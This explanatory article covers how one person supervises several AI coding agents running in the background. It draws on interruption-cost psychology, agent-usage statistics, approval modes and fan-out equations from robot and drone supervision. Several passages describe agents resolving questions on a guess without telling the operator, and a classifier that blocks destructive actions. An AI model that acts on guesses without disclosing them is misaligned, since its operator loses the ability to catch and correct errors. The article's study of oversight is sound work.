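# Supervising AI agents that run while the operator is away: interruption costs and notification design

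## What does supervising agents from a distance involve?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to read and edit files and run commands. It looks at the results and chooses its next step, so one instruction can lead to a long series of actions. The operator is the person who starts the agents and is responsible for what they do. Supervising from a distance means giving an agent an instruction, turning to something else, and coming back when a message arrives. A session is one agent working on one task, with its own history and workspace, and an operator can run several sessions at once.

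Programmers took up this way of working first. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that customers' agents took through its programming interface. Most of the evidence therefore concerns code, which is a favourable case for supervision because a programmer can run it and see whether it works. Checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort.

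In Anthropic's documentation for agent view, a Claude Code screen that lists background sessions, the operator types three tasks: fix a bug, review a proposed change, and find out why a test fails intermittently. Each task becomes a row on the screen. The operator moves to another window and returns when a row shows a question or a result. The sessions keep running even if the operator closes the screen. In Cursor, a rival product, new code, a chat message or a timer can start an agent, and developers get an alert only when the work needs their input or approval, according to The Hans India's *Cursor launches ‘Automations’ to let AI coding agents run tasks independently*.

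An agent can finish, stall or ask something at any moment, so an operator who switches to other work has to keep track of both. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom use agents several times a day. One said a task might take "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten of the 12 often stayed to watch for errors and felt they were wasting time. Eleven had switched to other work and often stayed on it longer than they intended.

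### Four sessions and a design document

An operator might be writing a design document, which explains how a team should build a new piece of software, while four coding sessions run. One repairs a login bug, one writes missing tests, one replaces an outdated payment library, and one looks for the cause of a slow page. Together they send about six messages an hour, at uneven intervals. These numbers are invented, but running several sessions at once is ordinary. Among the 14 experienced developers whom Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *ParallelPilot*, the most common setup was three sessions at once.

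A session is always in one of five states. A *running* session is working and needs nothing from the operator. A *blocked* session cannot continue until the operator replies. A *failed* session has ended because of an error. A *finished* session has stopped because the agent judges the task complete, though the operator may disagree. A *stalled* session still appears to be running but makes no progress, because a command hangs or the agent keeps retrying a fix that does not work.

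Stalls are the hardest of these to catch. Software can report when a session blocks, fails or finishes, but a stall produces no event to report, so somebody has to look. The developers in the study by Long and colleagues had built dashboards and spread terminals over several monitors, but they still missed agents that had stalled or were waiting for input. In Anthropic's data, slow, hanging or excessive work accounted for 17% of user interruptions, a figure that includes only the cases users noticed.

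Sessions send five kinds of message:

| Message | Content | State of the session | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission request | Whether the agent may carry out one specified action | Blocked | The payment session needs to install the new library |
| Clarifying question | A choice between options, or a gap in the instructions | Blocked, unless the agent goes on with a guess | The login session has found two possible repairs |
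| Failure | The error that ended the work | Failed | The test session cannot start its database |
| Completion | A result, ready for checking | Finished | The fourth session has found why the page is slow |
| Progress report | What the agent has done so far | Running | The payment session has converted half the files |

Permission requests and clarifying questions both block a session, but the operator answers a question by supplying knowledge or a preference, and a permission request by deciding whether to allow an action the agent has already chosen. In Agent view, the operator can answer a question by typing into a small panel on the list screen, but must enter the full session to resolve a permission request. Until then, anything typed into the panel waits in a queue.

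A notification is a message meant to get the operator's attention through a sound, a banner, a phone alert or a change on a screen, and its timing depends on settings that are easy to overlook. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code sends a notification about six seconds after a permission request and about 60 seconds after it finishes a response. Both delays give an operator who is still at the screen time to react first. Background sessions send notifications for needed input and completion only while agent view is open, according to Anthropic's guide to customising these alerts. An operator who closes agent view to concentrate on the design document therefore turns these notifications off, perhaps without knowing it.

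### Approving each action, or watching and stepping in

An operator can control an agent by approving each action before it happens. Claude Code originally required this by default for every file change and command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that nobody could start a large task and walk away under this rule. One instruction sets off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions. If each of the four sessions received one instruction and asked permission for every third action, the operator would face about 13 requests. An hour with six messages is possible only because the operator has already allowed most kinds of action.

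The other method is to let actions go ahead, follow the work, and interrupt when something looks wrong. People move towards it as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions ran the agent on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks something, or the user stops it. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as experienced users no longer checking every step and instead stepping in when it matters.

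That reading is plausible, but Anthropic itself raises two other possible explanations. Claude Code's default settings at the time encouraged new users to approve each action, so part of the trend may only reflect people finding the setting they had wanted from the start. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

The finding is little reassurance for an operator who is away, because interrupting an agent requires somebody at the screen. Without that person, actions are still approved automatically but nobody interrupts the agent, and we cannot tell from the February figures how well that arrangement works. Even watching an agent is hard. Most of the people Pu and colleagues interviewed could make little sense of the running record of an agent's steps. One had caught an agent "looking at the wrong folder", but another missed the end of a run while watching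 for it and said this happened all the time.

Some operators keep only one point of approval. IBM describes how Gabe Goodhart, one of its chief architects, runs three projects at once. For a new project, he agrees on a plan with the agent, lets it do almost anything inside the project's folder, and steps away. He makes every commit (a recorded change in the project's history) himself. He can therefore approve the work when he chooses after returning, and the agent does not have to wait for him at each step.

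Software can also approve actions on the operator's behalf. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, from 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of the company's individual and team plans pass each action through a classifier, a model that allows safe actions and blocks ones that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. An October update announced the same default for most other Claude apps. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. An absent operator therefore gets fewer permission requests, but the remaining ones tend to come from sessions that have already had problems, and those sessions can't continue until the operator returns.

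Many users had stopped approving actions one by one before the default changed. Anthropic reports that in June 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. When prompts did appear, users approved 97% of them. The June share of sessions is not directly comparable with the 20% and 40% from February, because the February figures group users by experience and the June figure covers all sessions.

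### How long agents run, and how often they ask

In Anthropic's February study, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which had barely changed for months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users' growing trust and ambition contributed alongside better models. It then fell somewhat from mid-January, while the number of users doubled.

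For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. They compared the Claude Code sessions in this set with Anthropic's results, providing an independent check.

| Measure | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile turn | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
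| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (new users) to 9% (experienced) | 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much code the agent writes |
| How often the agent asks for clarification | More often than users interrupt on complex tasks | 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, less often than users interrupt |

The two studies agree about duration but disagree about how often agents stop to ask questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It presents this as a useful form of oversight, but acknowledges that the agent may ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Baumann and colleagues found far fewer such stops and call the result surprising. The developers they studied are early adopters who work in public, which may explain some of the gap, and the two teams may also differ in what they count as a question. If the lower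 figure is closer to the truth, agents resolve most uncertainties without asking, and an absent operator learns of this only when reading the result.

In the sessions Anthropic analysed in June, people made about 70% of the decisions about the plan, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry it out.

The effect of a late answer also depends on why the agent stopped. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 21% of stops were to gather diagnostic information or test results, and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Missing passwords or other access accounted for 12%, and approval before an action for 11%. A late answer matters less when the agent could pick an approach itself, perhaps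 a good one, than when it needs a password that only the operator has.

Neither study closely matches the situation of the operator with the design document. Six messages an hour from four sessions means one message per session every 40 minutes, and turns that long are among the longest in both studies. Most recorded turns ended before anyone could have settled into other work.

### Answering at once, or answering late

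The operator still has to decide how quickly to respond. In the typical hour, the two permission requests and the clarifying question each block a session. If the operator answers every message as it comes, the sessions lose almost no time, but the operator's writing is split into stretches of ten minutes on average. If the operator checks only once an hour, and the three blocking messages come from different sessions, each of those sessions waits half an hour on average. Together they lose 90 of the four sessions' 240 minutes, not counting the session that failed. A session that blocks in the first minute loses nearly the whole hour, perhaps over a question that takes ten seconds to answer.

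Adding sessions makes this worse. The developers Long and colleagues studied started parallel sessions mainly to fill the time they spent waiting for a single agent. One who ran five or six at a time reported "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" and thought of it as full-time work again. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) compares three sessions that ask frequent questions to three colleagues interrupting at once, and treats the number of decisions a person can make as the overall limit. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, similarly writes that a person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or multiply.

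An agent can avoid the wait by going ahead on a guess. The operator then writes undisturbed and no session sits idle. But if the login session picks the wrong one of its two possible repairs at ten past the hour, it may spend the next 50 minutes building on the mistake, and the operator will have to find the error and undo the work on returning.

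## What does one interruption cost the person interrupted?

The operator may take ten seconds to answer the payment session's request to install a library, but can then need several minutes to get back into the design document. Interruption cost is the time, errors and strain that a notification adds to the work it interrupts, not counting the time spent answering it. Most of the research on it predates AI agents and deals with e-mail, chat, phone calls and on-screen puzzles, so it matters how closely the interruptions in each experiment resemble a question from a session.

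### From the alert to the first useful word

Suppose the operator is halfway through a paragraph about why the team should reject one design when the request arrives. An interruption then runs through five steps:

1. A banner or a sound announces the request.
2. The operator leaves the document, at once or after finishing the sentence. The time between the alert and this switch is the interruption lag.
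3. The operator reads the request and answers it.
4. The operator goes back to the document, perhaps after looking at other sessions or at e-mail.
5. The operator rereads the paragraph, remembers the argument and writes the next useful words. The time between returning and this first useful action is the resumption lag.

Published figures differ widely, partly because researchers measure different intervals. Laboratory experiments often measure only the resumption lag, the time between finishing with the interruption and resuming the original task, which is usually a matter of seconds. Field studies tend to measure the whole time away from the task, including responding to the interruption and anything else the person does before returning.

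### Why a suspended task is hard to pick up

Psychologists used to model a person's goals as a stack: finish the top one, and the one below is waiting, intact. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, dropped the stack and treated goals like any other memory. A goal, such as finishing the paragraph, has a level of activation that rises each time the person brings it to mind and fades as time passes. Whichever goal is most active at a given moment directs what the person does. Their simplified formula for activation is:

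m = ln(n / √T)

Here m is the activation, n is how often the person has brought the goal to mind, and T is the number of seconds since the goal was formed. The model assumes that someone concentrating on a goal can bring it to mind about ten times a second. Two seconds of concentration therefore give n = 20. With invented timings, the operator's two goals compare like this:

| Moment | Finishing the paragraph | Answering the request |
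|---|---|---|
| The operator has just decided what the paragraph should argue | 2.65 | – |
| One minute later, the operator has just taken up the request | 0.93 | 2.65 |
| Thirty seconds after that, the operator sends the answer | 0.73 | 1.26 |

The operator has brought both goals to mind equally often, but the writing goal is older, so it stays behind however long the operator waits. Random fluctuation may lift it now and then. To bring it back reliably takes a cue, which is something in view or in mind that the person associates with the goal and that adds to its activation. A half-finished sentence could do this. The operator must have noticed the cue together with the goal before leaving, though, because otherwise no association exists. (A real writer returns to the same goal many times, which raises n, so the table explains the order of events and does not predict minutes.)

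This makes the interruption lag valuable. Altmann and Trafton suggested teaching people to react to an alert by looking for a cue and linking it to what they were about to do. A later experiment supported the idea. Participants who got eight seconds' warning prepared more and resumed faster than those who got none, although the group without warning improved with practice. Small cues also help people resume. Parnin and Rugaber's *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* describes an experiment in which people took longer to resume after the researchers moved the mouse cursor from the last button clicked to a corner of the screen.

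Altmann and Trafton tested their model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs between pegs and form a new goal about every seven seconds. They discussed phone calls and other interruptions only as a proposal for future research. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) then interrupted people during a similar puzzle, the Tower of London. The longer a goal had been suspended, the longer participants took to retrieve it, as the model implies. They also took longer after a more complex interruption, so Hodgetts and Jones suggested that limits on mental processing may matter as much as time.

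Dario Salvucci objected in *On reconstruction of task context after interruption* (2010) that theories of resumption had relied almost exclusively on recall, whereas in many kinds of work people rebuild the context, according to the abstract listed on Sciweavers. For example, a writer who has forgotten the argument can reread the page. Both accounts favour leaving the document in view. If the operator mainly has to remember, a good cue could make the return almost immediate, but if the operator has to rebuild the context, the return will take as long as the rereading.

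*A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extended the memory for goals model to remembering to do something later. An operator has to do this after seeing a question and deciding to finish the page first.

### Getting back to work in an office

Iqbal and Horvitz logged the computers of 27 people at Microsoft during two weeks of ordinary work, 2,267 hours in all (*Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, 2007). The software recorded e-mail and chat alerts, open windows, and switches between windows. If someone switched to the program that sent an alert within 15 seconds of receiving it, the researchers counted the alert as the cause. They counted the interrupted task as resumed once the person had been back in the original program for more than 15 seconds.

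People responded that quickly to 41% of e-mail alerts and 71% of chat alerts. After an e-mail alert, they took nine and a half minutes on average to return to any of the programs they had left. If they had responded quickly, they then needed another 16 and a half minutes to get back to steady work. For chat alerts, the averages were eight and 11 minutes. People spent much of this time on things other than the message. Once in their e-mail program, they opened, wrote and sent other messages at several times their usual rate. While getting back to work, they switched between windows almost three times as often as before the alert.

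Iqbal and Horvitz also report that in 27% of cases people took more than two hours to get back to the window they had been using. The averages above can't include all of these cases, because 27% of cases at two hours or more would alone bring an average above 32 minutes. The most likely reason is that one result covers the whole group of suspended programs and the other covers only the window in use during the last 15 seconds. The two-hour figure suggests that people often drop a task for the time being.

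Nobody assigned the alerts at random, so we do not know how long these people would have kept working without them. Someone tired of a spreadsheet may be quicker to open an e-mail. All the participants Iqbal and Horvitz interviewed said they habitually checked their e-mail without any alert.

The logs partly support the theory of cues. People returned sooner to windows that were more than 75% visible than to those almost covered by other windows. The evidence that preparation helps is less clear. Before answering an alert, people finished paragraphs at a higher rate than usual, apparently to leave their work in order. But those who took their time before opening an e-mail needed 15 minutes and 50 seconds to resume, hardly less than those who switched at once. Iqbal and Horvitz suspect that people who choose when to switch also become more absorbed in e-mail, which would cancel the benefit.

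An operator who opens a screen listing every session runs the same risk. The payment session needs one answer, but the screen also shows the state of the other three, and each has something the operator could look into.

Programming is closer to what many operators do. Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 recorded coding sessions from 85 programmers. They measured the edit lag, the time between returning to the code and first changing it. It was under a minute in only 10% of sessions and over half an hour in about 30%. In sessions recorded in enough detail to follow movements through the code, programmers made their first change without looking elsewhere only 7.5% of the time. When they returned to the code they had last edited, they started editing within a minute 35% of the time. This fits Salvucci's point about rebuilding, because most programmers went through several parts of the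 program before they changed anything.

But edit lag is a poor measure of one short interruption. Parnin and Rugaber started a new session only after a break of 15 minutes or more, so a ten-second question would not appear in their data. They also could not tell whether someone was resuming old work or thinking about a new task, so they call their values an upper bound. Game Developer's *Programmer, Interrupted*, a popular summary of the research, omits this qualification and reports that programmers take 10 to 15 minutes to start editing code after an interruption.

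DeLine and Parnin (2010) surveyed 371 programmers for *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* and found that they rely heavily on notes to resume interrupted work. According to Parnin and Rugaber, written notes help people recall what they meant to do, but people who write notes remember less of the surrounding detail than people who make mental notes.

### Where the 23 minutes come from

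Many productivity articles cite *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) for the claim that it takes 23 minutes, or 23 minutes and 15 seconds, to recover from an interruption, but the paper doesn't report this result. Its closest number is 22.77 minutes, the average time participants took to answer a set of e-mails without interruption.

The 23-minute claim appears to come from a Gallup interview with Gloria Mark, who led the 2008 experiment, about her research on office work. In the interview, the figure is the average time people took to return to interrupted work that they resumed the same day. That time includes the interruption itself and any other tasks they took up before going back, so it is not a resumption lag and does not show that people were unable to concentrate for 23 minutes.

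Iqbal and Horvitz's averages provide a rough check on the famous number. Time away plus time to resume comes to about 26 minutes for e-mail, which is above that number, and 19 minutes for chat, which is below it. The number is therefore believable as a description of how office workers drift between tasks. Multiplying it by the operator's six messages an hour would be absurd, because the result would be more than two hours of recovery in every hour.

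### Working faster under strain

In the 2008 experiment, Mark and colleagues had 48 people, most of them German university students, play a human resources manager back from holiday. Each person answered 12 e-mails in each of three rounds, using a sheet of facts about the company. In one round nobody interrupted them. In the other two, a "supervisor" phoned or sent a chat message about every two minutes, asking about staff in one round and about unrelated matters, such as hot dogs for the company party, in the other. The researchers subtracted the time spent on the interruptions from the total time.

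| Average | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the e-mails (minutes) | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per e-mail | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Time pressure (1 to 20) | 11.0 | 12.7 | 12.2 |

People finished the e-mails about 10% faster when the supervisor kept interrupting, without making more errors or being less polite. They also reported more stress, frustration and effort. Mark and colleagues think that people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose. Some of the gain may come from shorter replies. When the questions were on the same topic as the e-mails, time fell by 11% and length by 7%. The experiment did not time the moments right after each interruption, so the faster pace may well have hidden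 a resumption lag.

The e-mails were easy, typically asking something like where to find information about internships, and the answer did not depend on the previous e-mail. People who lose their place in such work lose very little. Each round lasted only about 20 minutes, and Mark and colleagues could not tell whether people would get used to the strain over a longer period or suffer more from it. Their result is still a reason not to judge interruptions by output alone, because an operator may get through the usual amount of work in a day but be more tired afterward.

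### Alerts that the operator ignores

A progress report can distract the operator even if it needs no answer. In *The Attentional Cost of Receiving a Cell Phone Notification*, Stothart, Mitchum and Yehnert (2015) had people do a task that demanded constant attention while some of them received calls or texts on their own phones. Those people made more errors than people who got no notifications, even though they never touched their phones. The drop in performance was about as large as that found when people talk or text during a task. Stothart and colleagues suggest that people's minds probably wandered, since a buzz can make them think about who is calling and why.

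A notification disrupts concentration for about seven seconds, according to more recent research described in Dolan (2026), *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications*. People who checked their phones often or received many notifications were more distractible, and both measures predicted distractibility better than total screen time did. *Attention hijacked*, a preprint that may describe the same experiment, also found that notifications briefly slowed people down. Its participants did a Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's letters while the word spells a different colour.

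A seven-second delay matters when every second counts, but it is a small part of an hour spent writing. At six messages an hour, the operator would lose 42 seconds, provided they never go and look at what the alert is about. Phone alerts may be an imperfect guide, because a notification that a session has failed gives the operator a real problem to think about, which could occupy them for longer than curiosity about a text message.

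### Decisions under interruption

Interruptions affect easy and hard decisions differently. *The Influence of Task Interruption on Individual Decision Making* (Speier, Valacich and Vessey, 1999) reports two experiments with 238 students on a production management course. For the simple problems, students looked up figures in a machine schedule, added or subtracted, or identified a trend. For the complex ones, they ranked six possible warehouse sites using five kinds of cost, or decided how much paint a factory should produce and how many workers it needed. Partway through, a message replaced the problem on the screen, telling the student that their manager wanted some information. The problem came back once the student had supplied it.

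Students did better on simple problems when interrupted, but worse on complex ones. Speier and colleagues attribute both results to stress, which narrows attention. On a simple problem, people then ignore irrelevant information and work faster. A complex problem already takes up most of their capacity, so narrower attention makes them miss information they need or take shortcuts. Frequent interruptions made decisions on complex problems even worse. *The Influence of Task Interruptions on Individual Decision Making*, a working-paper version of the research, reports that interruptions made people faster on simple problems but slower and less accurate on complex ones. The same team found this difference between simple and complex tasks again in *The Effects of Interruptions, Task Complexity, and Information Presentation*.

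This helps explain the e-mail experiment, where the work was simple and people also sped up. The design document is like the warehouse and paint examples, because a choice in one part affects the others.

Yet an interruption does not always make a hard decision worse. Nicholas and Cohen (2016), in *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process*, asked 159 students to choose repeatedly among four gambles, each with four possible payouts that stayed hidden until the student clicked on them. In half the rounds, an eight-second interruption, most of it spent on arithmetic or judging rotated letters, broke into the choice. Students then took longer, looked at more payouts and partly started again, but they chose just as well. They could look up any payout again, so forgetting only slowed them down. An operator can likewise reread reasoning that is already on the page, but cannot look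 up an argument that was only in their head.

An interruption can harm the operator's answer to the agent as well as the document being written. Sophie Leroy's *Why is it so hard to do my work?* (2009) introduced the term "attention residue" for thoughts that stay with one task after a person has moved to another. In two experiments, people had trouble taking their minds off an unfinished task and did worse on the next one. Finishing the first task was not enough to prevent this, but finishing it under time pressure helped people stop thinking about it. If the same holds for operators, one who stops mid-paragraph to choose between two repairs for the login bug will still be thinking about the document while answering, and then about the bug after returning to the document.

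### Why one message costs more than another

Longer interruptions can be more disruptive because memory for the suspended goal fades with time, as Hodgetts and Jones found, and because a long answer gives the person more chances to get sidetracked. But Nicholas and Cohen cite research in which interruptions of only a few seconds led people to lose their place in a fixed sequence of steps.

An interruption's complexity is hard to judge from the length of the message. Permission to install a named library may need only a glance, while a choice between two repairs may take up two lines and still require the operator to recall how the login code works, which makes it harder to remember where they were in their own work. Someone who has just finished a step has less to remember, which is the reason for holding messages until a pause.

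The evidence conflicts on whether interruptions are less disruptive when they relate to the main task. Speier and colleagues found that unrelated interruptions did more harm to complex decisions, while the working paper found that related ones slowed people down more. Mark and colleagues found that the topic made no difference to speed, although office workers in earlier fieldwork had said they welcomed interruptions related to what they were doing. A 1989 study reviewed by Nicholas and Cohen found similar interruptions more disruptive. Mark and colleagues point out that "similar" has several meanings. An interruption can share a topic with the main task, or it can require the same mental operations, which makes the two easier to mix up. An operator who is writing about logins may welcome a question about the login session, because the answer could go into the document. The question may also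 leave the operator unsure which of two similar designs the paragraph was about.

The experiments that establish cause and effect are short and artificial, using puzzles with a new goal every few seconds, gambles, or e-mails that students answer from a fact sheet. The studies of real work cover whole days but cannot separate the effect of a message from the person's own wish for a change. The operator's situation is between these two, with an hour of demanding writing interrupted by questions that take anything from ten seconds to several minutes. A delay of seconds is a reasonable guess for the library request, because the document stays visible beside it. The login question could delay the writing by many minutes, especially if the operator opens the code to answer it and then checks the other sessions before going back.

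## How many agents can one person supervise at once?

The operator with four coding sessions can start a fifth or a twentieth, but each one adds questions to answer and results to check, and at some point the operator can no longer keep up. Robotics researchers worked on the same problem about 20 years ago because they wanted one person to direct several robots. They used the term "fan-out" for the number of robots (or, here, agents) that one operator can keep usefully at work.

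### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003) describes a robot that drives wherever its user points it and stops at the first tree or rock. Until it stops, the user can do something else. Neglect time is how long a robot or agent can be left alone before its work stops or falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the user then needs to get it going again. Olsen and Goodrich preferred the term interaction effort, because most of the work is mental and nobody can measure exactly how long a user spends thinking about a robot.

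A single robot takes up a share of the user's attention equal to interaction time divided by the sum of interaction time and neglect time. Fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into all the time the user has:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each of the operator's sessions runs for 40 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention. Fan-out is 40 / 5 + 1, or nine, because while one session runs unattended for 40 minutes, the operator can attend to eight others for five minutes each. Nine sessions take all of the operator's time. Four sessions take 20 of every 45 minutes, which leaves 25 for the design document.

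A question that takes ten seconds to answer can occupy the operator for five minutes because typing the answer is the smallest part of the work. A user supervising several robots has to choose which one to attend to, understand its situation, decide what it should do, and then give the command. Olsen and Goodrich thought that understanding the situation probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots become. Just as there is a resumption lag when the operator returns to a document, there is a similar delay on each visit to a session while the operator remembers what it was doing and why.

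Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), tested the equation with students who raced to search simulated mazes for prize money. Each student had 18 robots available, and fan-out was the average number in motion. Three kinds of robot had identical controls but different abilities:

| Robot's response to an obstacle | Fan-out in a dense maze | Fan-out in a more open maze |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 |
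| Bounces off and tries to get closer to the goal | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a route around the obstacles it can detect | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Fan-out rose with the robots' ability and fell with the difficulty of the maze. Olsen and Wood could not measure interaction time directly, so they calculated it from fan-out and the time robots stayed active. The result was about the same for all three kinds of robot, as expected if interaction time depends on the controls and not on the robot.

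But neglect time was consistently shorter in use than in Olsen and Wood's first tests, which measured how long robots could be left alone before they got stuck. Students saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, or gave the robots short, safe goals because they did not trust them with longer ones. Interaction time also rose with the number of robots. In races with one kind of robot at different speeds, the calculated effort per robot was 3.5 when students kept more than four robots moving and about 2.5 when they kept fewer than two moving. An operator who times a single session and puts the result into the equation will therefore overestimate how many sessions they can manage.

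### Agents that wait for the operator

Nine sessions fit only if they call one after another at even intervals, and the operator notices each call at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped both assumptions for people who supervise unmanned aircraft. An aircraft may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one. It may also wait because the operator has lost track of the situation and does not know that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added both delays to the equation:

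fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each session waits ten minutes for the operator's attention, fan-out falls from nine to 40 / 15 + 1, or about 3.7, so one person can supervise three agents at once.

Ten minutes is not an extravagant figure. Standard queueing theory gives the delay from the queue alone, if calls come at random, the time needed for each varies randomly around five minutes, and the operator answers them in order and does no other work:

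| Sessions started | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait in the queue | Sessions running at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 1 minute | 2.6 |
| 6 | 61% | 4 minutes | 4.9 |
| 9 | 83% | 9 minutes | 6.6 |
| 12 | 95% | 18 minutes | 7.6 |

Going from nine to 12 sessions adds only one running session but doubles the wait. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. With these timings, the operator passes that point between seven and eight sessions.

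The delay from losing track can be worse. Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation in which each person supervised four aircraft on a bombing mission, rerouted them after unexpected events, and in some cases armed and fired the weapons. Including waiting times lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and most of the waiting came from loss of situation awareness. Predicted capacity still fell by 36% in a highly automated version in which people mainly handled exceptions. Automation shortens queues but does not make people notice problems, and they point out that awareness can fall from boredom as well as overload. An operator absorbed in a design document could miss an agent's request for attention for ten minutes even with only one session running.

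The revised equation counts a minute of waiting the same as a minute of the operator's work, even if the operator spends that minute writing. This makes sense for aircraft, where a long wait can cause the mission to fail, but a coding session that waits for permission to install a library usually loses only time. Cummings and Mitchell call their result an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles someone can control. The limit of three applies to an operator who wants to keep every session working. Someone willing to let sessions sit idle can start more, though the extra ones will add little.

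### Why coding agents do not fit the equation

Both equations describe identical vehicles that work independently and have a stable average neglect time, and an operator whose job is to keep them moving. Coding sessions differ in each of these ways.

Their neglect time is far more irregular. A turn in Claude Code can last a few seconds or more than 45 minutes, so an average is a poor guide to when the agent will next need help. Neglect time may also change as the agent is used. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices and concluded that agents undermine the assumption that a system behaves in use as it did in tests. Each output of an agent becomes the input for its next step, so differences between runs can build up. An agent that keeps a memory also changes from week to week, even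 if its software stays the same. Richard and colleagues did not measure neglect time, but their argument implies that a session that could run alone for 40 minutes last month may need help after ten today.

The operator may also be unable to tell when the neglect time has ended. Olsen and Goodrich noticed a mild form of this in a robot that speeds towards its target and into a dead end, and looks effective until it has to turn around. A login session that has chosen the wrong repair can look effective for much longer, because it keeps producing code and passing tests.

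Sessions also interfere with one another when they edit the same files. Long and colleagues report that one developer interviewed for the ParallelPilot study tried overlapping work and spent "more time later reconciling all of the differences" than the tasks would have taken one by one. Eleven of the 14 developers divided their code and tasks to keep agents out of each other's work. The equation doesn't include the planning this requires before any session starts.

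It has no term for checking finished work either. A maze robot that reaches its target has plainly done so, but somebody must read the payment session's code before a team relies on it. Review can be added to interaction time. If r is the number of minutes of review that each minute of agent work requires, then, ignoring waits:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + r × neglect time) + 1

Suppose 40 minutes of agent work take 15 minutes to review, so r is 0.375. Fan-out is then 40 / (5 + 15) + 1, or three, even if no session ever waits. An agent that runs alone for 400 minutes raises it only to 3.6. However long the neglect time becomes, fan-out stays below 1 / r + 1, or about 3.7 here. Longer unattended runs therefore raise fan-out very little unless each minute of agent work also becomes quicker to check.

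### How many sessions developers run

Eight of the 14 developers Long and colleagues interviewed usually ran three sessions at once, and most of the group ran two to four. The most sessions each developer had ever run on their own machine ranged from three to eight, with five developers reporting a maximum of five. One also had a separate cloud setup that handed out small, isolated fixes to 20 sessions. All 14 said coordinating and monitoring the sessions took effort.

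These people should be near the top of the range, because Long and colleagues recruited them inside a Microsoft research organisation and asked for extensive experience with more than two sessions at a time. Ten had worked this way more than 30 times. But the interviews only record what they chose to do, and nobody measured whether a fourth session would have made their work better or worse. Their usual three sessions match the examples above only by coincidence, since the minutes in those examples are invented.

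Memory was a common difficulty. One developer would concentrate on one window and then be unable to remember, or even find, what they had told the agent in another. Another felt "like a quarterback across three sessions" and sometimes missed alerts while absorbed in one of them. Several reduced the load by following one main session closely and checking the others later.

Four signals most often made these developers step in:

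| Signal | What the developer did |
|---|---|
| The session had finished | Moved it on to the next task |
| The agent asked for clarification | Answered at once, if they noticed |
| An error or bug appeared | Dealt with it at once, if they noticed |
| Something took much longer than expected | Looked at the session to see whether it needed help |

The developers most often missed requests for clarification and errors, the two signals that call for an immediate response. They would switch to another session and find it stuck on an unanswered question. They noticed delays only when they were large, such as when a deployment that normally took two or three minutes was still running after ten. Cummings and Mitchell found the same kind of waiting in their study of aircraft operators, but here it occurred with only a handful of sessions. Better displays may help somewhat, since developers with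 a supervision tool ran about one more session at their peak in the experiment that followed these interviews.

### Leaving an agent creates two things to watch

Neglect time counts as free time in the equation. Olsen and Wood already saw that this can be wrong, because a user who does not trust a robot's distance gauge will spend that time watching it drive, even though it needs no help.

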